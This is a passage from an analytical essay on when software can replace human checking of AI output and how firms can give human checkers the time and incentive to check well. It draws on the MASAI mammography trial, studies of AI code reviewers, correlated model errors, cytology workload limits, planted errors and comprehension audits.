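A firm with too few people who can check AI output could have software do some of the checking. Human checks are expensive and miss many errors. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of the silent bugs, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters made worse decisions by overruling an accurate AI. The software company that moved much of its code review to AI saw no rise in reverts. If software can find about as many errors for a dollar as a skilled checker finds in an hour, that hour is better spent checking something riskier.

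### When less human checking is right

Replacing a human check is right if the expected loss from the extra escaped errors is smaller than the value of the human time saved:

p × (d_h − d_a) × L < C_h − C_a

Here p is the chance that a document contains an error, d_h and d_a are the detection rates of the human and automated checks, and C_h and C_a are their costs. L is the total loss to everyone affected by an undetected error.

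Suppose 5% of reports contain an error that would cost $4,000 if missed. A person finds 80% of these errors for $60 a report, and software costs $1 a report.

| What replaces the person | Detection rate | Extra expected loss per report | Checking cost saved | Is it right to switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $160 | $60 | No |
| Weak software | 40% | $80 | $59 | No |
| Good software | 70% | $20 | $59 | Yes |
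| Better software | 85% | −$10 | $59 | Yes |

In this example, the software's detection rate can be up to 29 percentage points lower than the person's and the software is still the better choice. But a firm that bears only 30% of the losses would gain by switching in every row, including the first, where it drops the human check and puts nothing in its place.

The firm could also use both checks. After the good software has run, 1.5% of reports still contain an error. If the person finds 80% of these errors, the human check prevents $48 of expected loss, which is less than its $60 cost. After the weak software has run, the human check prevents $96 of expected loss, so it is worth keeping.

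False alarms reduce the saving. If the software wrongly flags 10% of the sound reports and clearing each false alarm takes $20 worth of a person's time, that adds about $1.90 per report. The harder problem is that a firm must know the detection rates to use the formula.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Suppose you want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, an even number is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2m and 2n. The proof has to name a whole number that is half their sum, which is m + n. It then has to justify the equation 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), for example by citing the distributive law, which is already proved in Lean's library.

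A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms or an earlier theorem, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted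 simpler proofs within days.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For example, a proof that "one program solves 3-SAT quickly for every n" would refute the hypothesis. "For every n, some program solves 3-SAT quickly" sounds similar but is easy to prove and refutes nothing. For any particular n there are only finitely many lists of conditions, so a program could store all the answers. Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement.

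The person should also look for hidden assumptions. Lean lets authors add their own axioms or use a placeholder for missing steps, but it can list any that a proof relies on. The kernel could also contain a bug, though running a second, separately written checker makes that much less of a worry. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof, and is where human judgment matters most.

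Few office documents contain claims that can be formally proved. Software can check the arithmetic in a market report, for example, but it can't prove that the market will grow. Even when a programmer can prove that a program sorts any list correctly, the proof doesn't establish that customers wanted a sorted list.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a partial replacement for human checking of mammograms. In standard screening, two radiologists read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

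In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI mostly replaced the second reader.

The next table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. They are the table's closest measure of escaped errors, although some may have grown after the screening.

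| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The interval-cancer result is less certain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is compatible with a change between a 35% fall and an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the AI narrowly passed. If the two groups had had equal rates, a trial of this size would probably not have ruled out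 a 20% rise.

In a breast cancer screening trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. This comparison probably overstates the AI's benefit, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial's analyses didn't measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

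MASAI is still much better evidence than a test of the software alone. It measured what happened when radiologists worked with the AI, including any tendency to look less carefully at images with low scores. But it recruited women for only 20 months, so it can't show whether radiologists' attention would fade over several years of using a reliable system.

The result may also not carry over to other clinics. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and didn't assess cost-effectiveness. Software updates can also change how a system scores scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of one such system gave its top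 score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. Under MASAI's rule, an update like this would change which women get a second reader. The new version may well be better, but a trial of the old version didn't test it.

### AI reviewers of code

Researchers can test AI code reviewers on bugs that people have already found. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 such tests from public projects. In half of them, human reviewers had caught the bug before the code was merged, and in the other half, people found it only later.

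The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, mentioned the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time and cost about $3 a review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A model from five months earlier had found 47.7% overall. The AI reviewers did considerably worse on a large company's private code, partly because understanding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project.

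This test measured detection but not false alarms. The best reviewer made about six comments per pull request, and somebody has to work out which ones matter.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked Claude models to accept or reject 90 AI-written code changes. All 90 had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At its highest tested effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). The other models and settings accepted 47% to 78% of the wrong changes.

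Suppose 1,000 changes arrive and 167 are wrong, about the rate in the data Shen and colleagues used. At the rates they measured, Opus 5.5 would stop 91 of the wrong changes, let the other 76 through and reject 48 correct ones, for about $120. That is good value as an extra check. Whether it could replace a human reviewer depends on what the human would have caught and how much harm the 76 wrong changes would do.

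These error rates are rough. With only 35 correct changes in the sample, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 19%. The strict tests may also have demanded too much. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong, so some of the AI's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable decisions. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, though the results do little to promote it.

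An AI reviewer can seem very good while missing most bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A developer who sees mostly useful comments could easily conclude that the code has been thoroughly checked. The best systems in this test found about a third of the defects, far fewer than in the test by Yang and colleagues. However, the researchers' own AI reviewers couldn't run code or use other tools.

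Data on real pull requests are harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Developers merged 45% of those that only bots had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame unhelpful bot comments for the gap. But maintainers may also leave unwanted pull requests to the bots, and a merge doesn't show that the code was good.

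AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume either. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, people who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. AI comments also create work. Of the developers who had seen them on a pull request, 89% had checked whether they were valid or relevant. In the same group, 54% said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

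### When two checks miss the same error

Having a second AI check the first one's review can be a cheap way to catch errors the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. If each check misses 20% of errors and the misses are independent, 20% × 20% = 4% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 20% still get past.

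Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both miss rates are 20%, the formula becomes 4% + 16% × ρ.

In one study, researchers had 15 AI models judge true and false statements, and measured how often pairs of models wrongly accepted the same false one. When the researchers read the judgments from the models' internal activity, these errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two checks each miss 20% of errors, both would miss about 10% of errors at the first correlation and 8% at the second, compared with 4% if the checks were independent.

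Using a checker from another company helps only slightly. Both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families, and a second way of reading the models' judgments showed no benefit. A more accurate checker can help more. If two models each missed 15% of false statements instead of 20%, and the correlation between their misses stayed at 0.36, the share missed by both would fall from about 10% to 7%.

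But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which could reduce that gain. Gorbett and colleagues also had their models judge the same fixed statements, and errors may overlap more when one model checks another's writing.

Adding many more models as judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

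The pattern is similar in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. A firm that measures how often two models fail together could therefore underestimate how often a large group does.

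*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. Some of the agents had been instructed to argue against the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. Running the code was more useful than asking another 80 agents would have been, because the test didn't depend on the same reasoning.

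A person and an AI also seem to make fairly different mistakes. In the data from Yang and colleagues, human reviewers missed half of the bugs and the best AI missed 28.1%. If their misses were independent, 14% of the bugs would have escaped both. The actual figure was 17.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. The 50% human miss rate is a result of the sampling, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. Still, the small overlap suggests that a human reviewer can add more to an AI's check than a second AI with similar accuracy could.

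### Telling substitution from omission

An automated check can replace a human one only if it has a known target to find. Lean checks a proof against a precise statement, and doctors can confirm whether a woman has cancer. A code reviewer often has a clear target too, but the dispute over 32 of the 55 wrong changes shows how easily the target can become unclear. Two experts may not agree on what would count as an error in a consultant's strategy report.

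Somebody also has to find out what the automated check missed. The Swedish researchers followed women for two years, but a consulting client may never learn that a figure was wrong. Without outcome data, a firm can't tell whether the check catches 70% of errors or 10%, so it doesn't know whether the check adequately replaces the human one. The check could also catch most ordinary errors but miss the ones that the AI producing the work tends to make, if both have the same weaknesses.

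A trial can measure all of this together, including how people behave once the software is in place. A firm could randomly send some documents to the automated check and others to a person, then count the errors found later in each group. Lean's kernel doesn't need such a trial, because its rules guarantee that an accepted proof is valid.

Good trials of automated checks need a lot of documents. Suppose 1% of documents currently reach users with an error, and the firm wants to rule out a rise of more than a fifth, to above 1.2%. Even if the automated check is exactly as good as the human one, the firm would need about 78,000 documents to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rise. If 10% of documents reached users with an error, about 7,000 would be enough.

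The software company with the doubled output target handled more than enough pull requests to run the larger trial. A solo lawyer would have too little work to run one and would have to rely on someone else's trial of the same tool on similar work.

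## Measures that give people reason and time to check

If a firm can't show that software catches enough errors, it still needs people to check, and they need enough time and a reason to use it well. Fines and lawsuits can give them a reason, and workload limits can give them time. The best-known example of a workload limit comes from medical laboratories.

### A daily limit on slides

In a cervical smear test, a laboratory worker examines a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on several women harmed by missed abnormalities. Workers at some of the laboratories involved were reading about 200 slides a day or more, according to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012). Some laboratories also paid workers by the case, which rewarded them for hurrying.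 *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes this pay and the reforms that followed.

Regulations under a 1988 act of Congress let each person read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who reads for four hours can read only 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each reader and reassess it every six months. If a reader goes over the limit, the laboratory must have all of that day's slides read again.

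Limiting how many slides each person can read a day raises laboratories' costs, because they need more readers for the same number of slides. But the limit applies to every laboratory, so a careful one doesn't lose business to a rival whose staff read 200 slides a day.

The figure of 100 came from expert opinion, as Gutierrez (2016) notes in *Cytology Workload Issues*. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists lower limits of 80 for Canada, 70 for Australia and 32 for the UK. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, considers the US limit one of the main reasons that smear testing has improved since 1988. She may well be right, but she also credits reviews of old slides, and because the rule is national, there are no similar laboratories without the limit to compare against.

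There is better evidence on what happens when people read faster, because computer-assisted reading raised the daily limit on slides. Software picks out the places on a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The reader looks at those, and searches the whole slide only if something looks wrong. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 2003, it allowed up to 200 slides a day. Readers in the trials had worked about three to eight hours a day, and the daily figures assumed they could keep the same pace for a full eight.

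Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, asked three readers to speed up in stages and found that accuracy fell significantly above 100 slides a day. A similar study of three readers using a second system had similar results. According to Elsheikh, most of the missed cases had abnormal cells in at least one of the places the software had picked out, so the readers had looked at those cells without flagging them.

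*Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compared results from three large trials. Computer-assisted readers found 7% more abnormal slides than people who read by hand under ordinary conditions. But they found 19% fewer than people who read by hand for under six hours a day, with no more than 50 slides and at least six minutes for each. The comparison is between different laboratories, so time may not explain all of the difference, but the results suggest that the software's advantage depended partly on how rushed the people reading by hand were.

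In 2010 the FDA settled how to count slides towards the limit of 100 when software helps (FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*).

| What the reader does | Counts as | Time this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the places the software picked | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| Searches the whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Does both | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

This gives readers extra time for suspicious slides, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to want fewer slides treated as suspicious. A reader can get through 142 slides a day if 20% need both steps, and 166 if the reader treats only 10% as suspicious. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that full searches tend to become less common as workloads rise, and that detection falls along with them. It carries a recommendation that readers fully search at least 15% of slides, or twice the share that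 turn out to be abnormal if that is higher.

The limit can also become a target. The regulation, as quoted by Roberson (2012), forbids treating it as one, but one inspector told Paxton that between 95% and 99% of readers had the maximum as their personal limit. The same inspector had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself, and laboratories were always surprised by the breaches he found with a calculator.

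Gutierrez, who worked at the FDA, proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones based on each reader's recent reading times. A reader who rushed for a few weeks could then be allowed to read more slides, although the proposal might keep everyone's weights within a set range. The question of how many slides a reader should be allowed will keep coming up as tools get faster. Murphy and colleagues found that a newer AI system cut the average reading time from 138 seconds to 70, while agreement with the final diagnosis stayed similar. The system's instructions still call for supervisors to set individual limits (Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024)).

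An employer could set the same kind of limit for AI drafts. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checks 80 drafts a day lets 1.47 errors through. If the firm limits each reviewer to 40 drafts and hires a second one, the two together let 0.54 through. If the second reviewer costs $400 a day, the firm pays about $430 for each extra error caught, which is cheap for a court filing but expensive for a product description. The limit would also have to account for length, or staff could combine three drafts into one.

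### Planting known errors

People with enough time to check may still not pay attention. Airports address this with software that inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that it was a test. A firm could do the same with AI drafts by changing a figure or reversing the meaning of a sentence before the draft reaches the checker.

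Planting errors in drafts makes errors less rare. If 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and the firm plants errors in another 40, 5% of the drafts contain an error instead of 1%. In the laboratory experiments on rare targets, making targets more common helped people find them, but it also caused more false alarms and worked mainly for the kinds of target that the experimenters had planted.

Planting errors also measures the checker's detection rate, which is otherwise hard to know. A checker who finds 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. If the same checker has found 12 real errors, the firm can estimate that there were 15 in total and that the checker missed three. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the checker catches only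 40% of the AI's own errors, the estimate rises to 30 errors in total, of which the checker missed 18.

Moriarty complains that the slides in skill tests for smear readers are too clear, and that people have mostly become better at taking the test. Hidden errors avoid part of this problem, because people don't know when they are being tested. But a manager who wants good results can still plant errors that are easy to spot, and checkers may learn to recognise the style of whoever plants them.

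The employer pays to create the planted errors and for the time people spend reporting them. If a checker finds 32 of the 40 planted errors and each takes five minutes to write up, the reports take more than two and a half hours. The other eight would go to clients unless the software removed them, so the firm needs a reliable record of every change it has made. A wrong dose planted in a medical document could do a lot of harm if the software failed to remove it.

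### Random re-checks

A firm can also have a second person re-check some of the documents and penalise people who skipped the first check. Suppose skipping a check saves time worth c to the checker. The firm re-checks a share q of documents, a re-check exposes a skipped check with probability e, and the penalty is P. Checking is worthwhile for the checker if:

q × e × P > c

The firm therefore has to re-check more than c/(eP) of the documents. The table assumes that the time saved is worth $60 to the checker and that the penalty, perhaps a lost bonus, costs the checker $2,000.

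| What the re-check looks for | Value of e | Share the firm must re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, if 5% of drafts have one | 3.2% | 94% |
| Real errors, if 1% of drafts have one | 0.64% | More than 100% |
| A planted error | 80% | 3.8% |
| Notes showing where each figure came from | 90% | 3.3% |

In the first row, the checker and the re-checker each find 80% of errors. A careful checker still misses some errors and can be penalized for them, so e is only the additional risk from skipping, which is 5% × 80% × 80% = 3.2%. The 90% in the last row is a guess.

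As AI improves, penalising people for real errors becomes a weaker way of making them check. If 1% of drafts contain an error, even re-checking every draft wouldn't be enough to make people check at this penalty, because most skipped checks would have found nothing. The firm has to look for evidence of the check itself, such as notes or whether the person caught planted errors. Notes are easier to fake, since an AI model can fill in page numbers for someone who never opened the source, so the re-checker should open a few of the sources too.

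The re-checker also needs a reason to be careful. US laboratories must re-read a tenth of the slides reported as normal, but Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argues that they have little incentive to re-read them carefully, because finding few errors makes the first readers look good. The next table, adapted from Gill's examples, shows the results for 100 abnormal slides if the laboratory re-reads every slide that the first reader called normal.

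| Found by the first reader | Share of the rest found by the re-reader | Miss rate the laboratory sees | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 80 | 25% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 70 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 30% |

The laboratory with the worst first reader looks slightly better than the other two. Gill also cites a laboratory that re-read 200,000 slides over three months and found no errors in the work of 33 of its 65 readers.

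Paying re-checkers for each error they find would give them a reason to look, but the payments may have to be large. If 1% of documents still contain an error, and a re-checker finds 80% of those errors at a cost of $60 a document, the firm must pay $7,500 per error found to cover the re-checker's time. Payments that large encourage people to report trivial faults, as curl's rewards did, or to arrange with an author to leave errors in and split the money. Planting errors could make smaller payments sufficient, because re-checkers would find errors more often.

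Penalties also cost careful checkers money. With errors planted in 3.8% of documents, a checker who always checks but misses 20% of planted errors would lose about $15 a document in penalties, and would reasonably want higher pay to make up for it. The firm can reduce this cost by penalising only people who miss far more than their colleagues. Gill warns that laboratories can discipline readers unfairly because they don't know how to compare readers' miss rates statistically.

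### Accountability and pay for accuracy

The formula depends on people responding to consequences, which experiments support only partly. In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable for how they used automation had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

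In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick did find that people made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid when they were held accountable for accuracy or for overall performance. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter can't add much to that feeling. Accountability may have more effect on an employee who approves 200 documents a week.

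Money can also reduce reliance on wrong advice. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. They found that the size of the payment for correct answers affected how often people followed wrong suggestions. The experimenters knew the correct answer to each maze, but an employer who wants to pay for accurate market reports first has to find out which ones were accurate.

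In the model by Huang and colleagues, giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success can help or harm the employer, depending on the worker. Suppose the employer gives up 1 of its 14 units of benefit from each success, so the worker gains 9 instead of 8. The AI is free and right 65% of the time, and both workers in the table have a checking skill of 0.1.

| Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | What the worker does before | What the worker does after | Employer's payoff |
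|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | Delegates without checking | Does the task by hand | Rises from 4.9 to 6.3 |
| 2.5 | Delegates without checking | Delegates without checking | Falls from 4.9 to 4.3 |

The bonus leads the faster worker to stop using AI, which raises the success rate from 65% to 75%. The slower worker takes the extra money without changing how they work, and neither worker starts checking AI output.

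Paying directly for checking effort works better in the model. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14. A worker with a skill of 0.5 checks harder, and the success rate rises from 75.6% to 77.2%. But the employer has to observe the effort. In practice it might see only how long a document was open on the screen, and a worker can leave a document open without checking it.

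### Making a check quicker

A firm can avoid much of this monitoring by making checks faster. Tracing the 100 claims in the consultant's report took five hours, partly because the checker had to find the right page of each source. If the AI tool links each claim to the exact sentence that supports it, and confirming a claim then takes 30 seconds, the job takes 50 minutes and, at $60 an hour, costs $50 instead of $300. Cutting the 60 claims that the client doesn't need would reduce the cost to $20.

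Links beside an AI's claims make it easier to see whether the cited sources support them, and the toolmaker pays most of the cost of adding the links. But they don't help a checker notice a better source that the AI didn't use. A checker who sees a link beside every sentence may also assume that someone has already followed the links.

Explanations have a similar weakness. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that such explanations often don't make the answer much easier to check. In their maze experiments, the difficulty of using an explanation affected how often people followed wrong advice. A route drawn through the maze is easier to check than a paragraph about why the AI chose the exit, because a person can follow the route with their eyes.

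Another approach is to highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. Sarti and colleagues tested this in their post-editing study with 42 professional translators. Some of the 24 who did the main editing task saw no highlights. Others saw highlights on passages that earlier translators had agreed needed changing, passages that an error-detection model had flagged, or passages where the translation model's uncertainty was high.

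Translators who saw highlights corrected more of the planted serious errors, but the results for all errors were much more mixed. The table shows the average number of errors graders later found in a sample of 148 passages.

| Highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before any editing | 150 | 134 |
| None | 98 | 101 |
| Chosen by earlier translators | 44 | 120 |
| Error-detection model | 99 | 134 |
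| Translation model's uncertainty | 119 | 84 |

The best highlights more than halved the errors left in the Italian translations, but the same kind did worse than no highlights in Dutch. Each figure after the first row averages only three translators, so one careful or careless person could explain much of the difference. Highlights didn't consistently save time either. Two-thirds of the translators who had them worked slower with them on medical texts, and two-thirds worked faster with them on social media posts.

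Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". The higher correction rate for planted errors suggests that some translators were mistaken, but they may soon switch off a tool they dislike.

Highlights could also draw attention away from the rest of the text. Suppose a checker normally finds 60% of errors. With highlights, the checker finds 80% of the errors in highlighted passages and 40% of the errors elsewhere. If the tool highlights 62% of the errors, the overall rate rises to 65%. If it highlights only 40%, the rate falls to 56%. Translators could miss even more errors if an agency paid them to read only the highlighted passages.

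### Moving checks to the author

The person who asked an AI for code knows what it should do, so they can often check it faster than a colleague can. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to understand an AI-written change. If the person who requested it first spends 20 minutes checking it and writing a clear explanation, the reviewer may need only 30 minutes. The team then saves 10 minutes with one reviewer and 40 with two.

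Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated this kind of change among the most helpful ways of coping with AI-written code, along with more organisational support for review. The researchers recommend requiring code authors to use an AI reviewer and address its comments before asking a person. The ratings reflect developers' impressions of what had helped, so they don't show that fewer errors got past review.

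This arrangement takes 20 minutes of the author's time, so the author may try to avoid it, for example by having AI write the explanation. A reviewer can return any change that its author can't explain, but this works only if managers accept the delay, and a junior developer may hesitate to return a senior colleague's work. The author's check also shouldn't replace the reviewer's, because an author who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when checking the code.

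Employers can also count review as part of people's output. In the earlier example of a developer who divides the week between writing and reviewing, a bonus of $12 per hour of writing leads to 32 hours of writing and 8 of reviewing. A bonus of $6 per hour for both leads to 20 hours of each. The developer still works 40 hours, and the bonus costs $240 instead of $384. The employer gets less code, which is a loss if the code was worth more than the extra reviewing.

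This assumes that the employer can measure an hour of careful review. If it counts approvals instead, the developer can earn the bonus by approving everything. The employer could reduce this risk by planting a few known bugs in the queue and paying for reviews only if the developer finds a reasonable share of those bugs.

### Testing whether people understand what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts choose a piece of AI-written research or software and question the team responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. They propose this for companies developing the most advanced AI, but any employer could ask an analyst where a figure in a report came from.

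The auditors first study the work without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at too short notice for the team to learn the material. Team members can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Every important part of the design, the code and the process behind it needs at least one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain an AI model's behavior better than the field as a whole can.

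A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit may have to stop all releases and withdraw earlier ones. Teams can appeal.

If a fraction f of pieces of work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. At 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 29%.

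The audits would give individuals only a modest reason to understand their work. Suppose a unit completes 200 pieces of work a quarter and has 17 audits, so each piece has an 8.5% chance of being audited. If understanding one properly takes five hours worth $300, failing an audit would have to cost the person more than about $3,500 to make that effort worthwhile. Bodkin and colleagues don't want failures to affect anyone's performance review, partly so that people will answer honestly. Failures would instead mostly affect the managers whose releases are on hold. That may be appropriate, since managers decide how much time the team has.

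The company would pay for the auditors, who need as much expertise as the people they question and a long introduction to its systems. It would also lose time whenever a release had to wait. A team could game the audit by preparing one good speaker for each project or learning the answers to likely questions. The auditors are supposed to counter this by asking follow-up questions and looking for records showing that someone understood the work when they approved it.

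No trial has tested the proposal yet. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more if they might be audited, and cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues on people who felt accountable. A study of pilots two years later found no effect, which is a reason to test that expectation before relying on it. A team that passes the audit may still have made a mistake, because people can clearly and completely explain a design that doesn't work.
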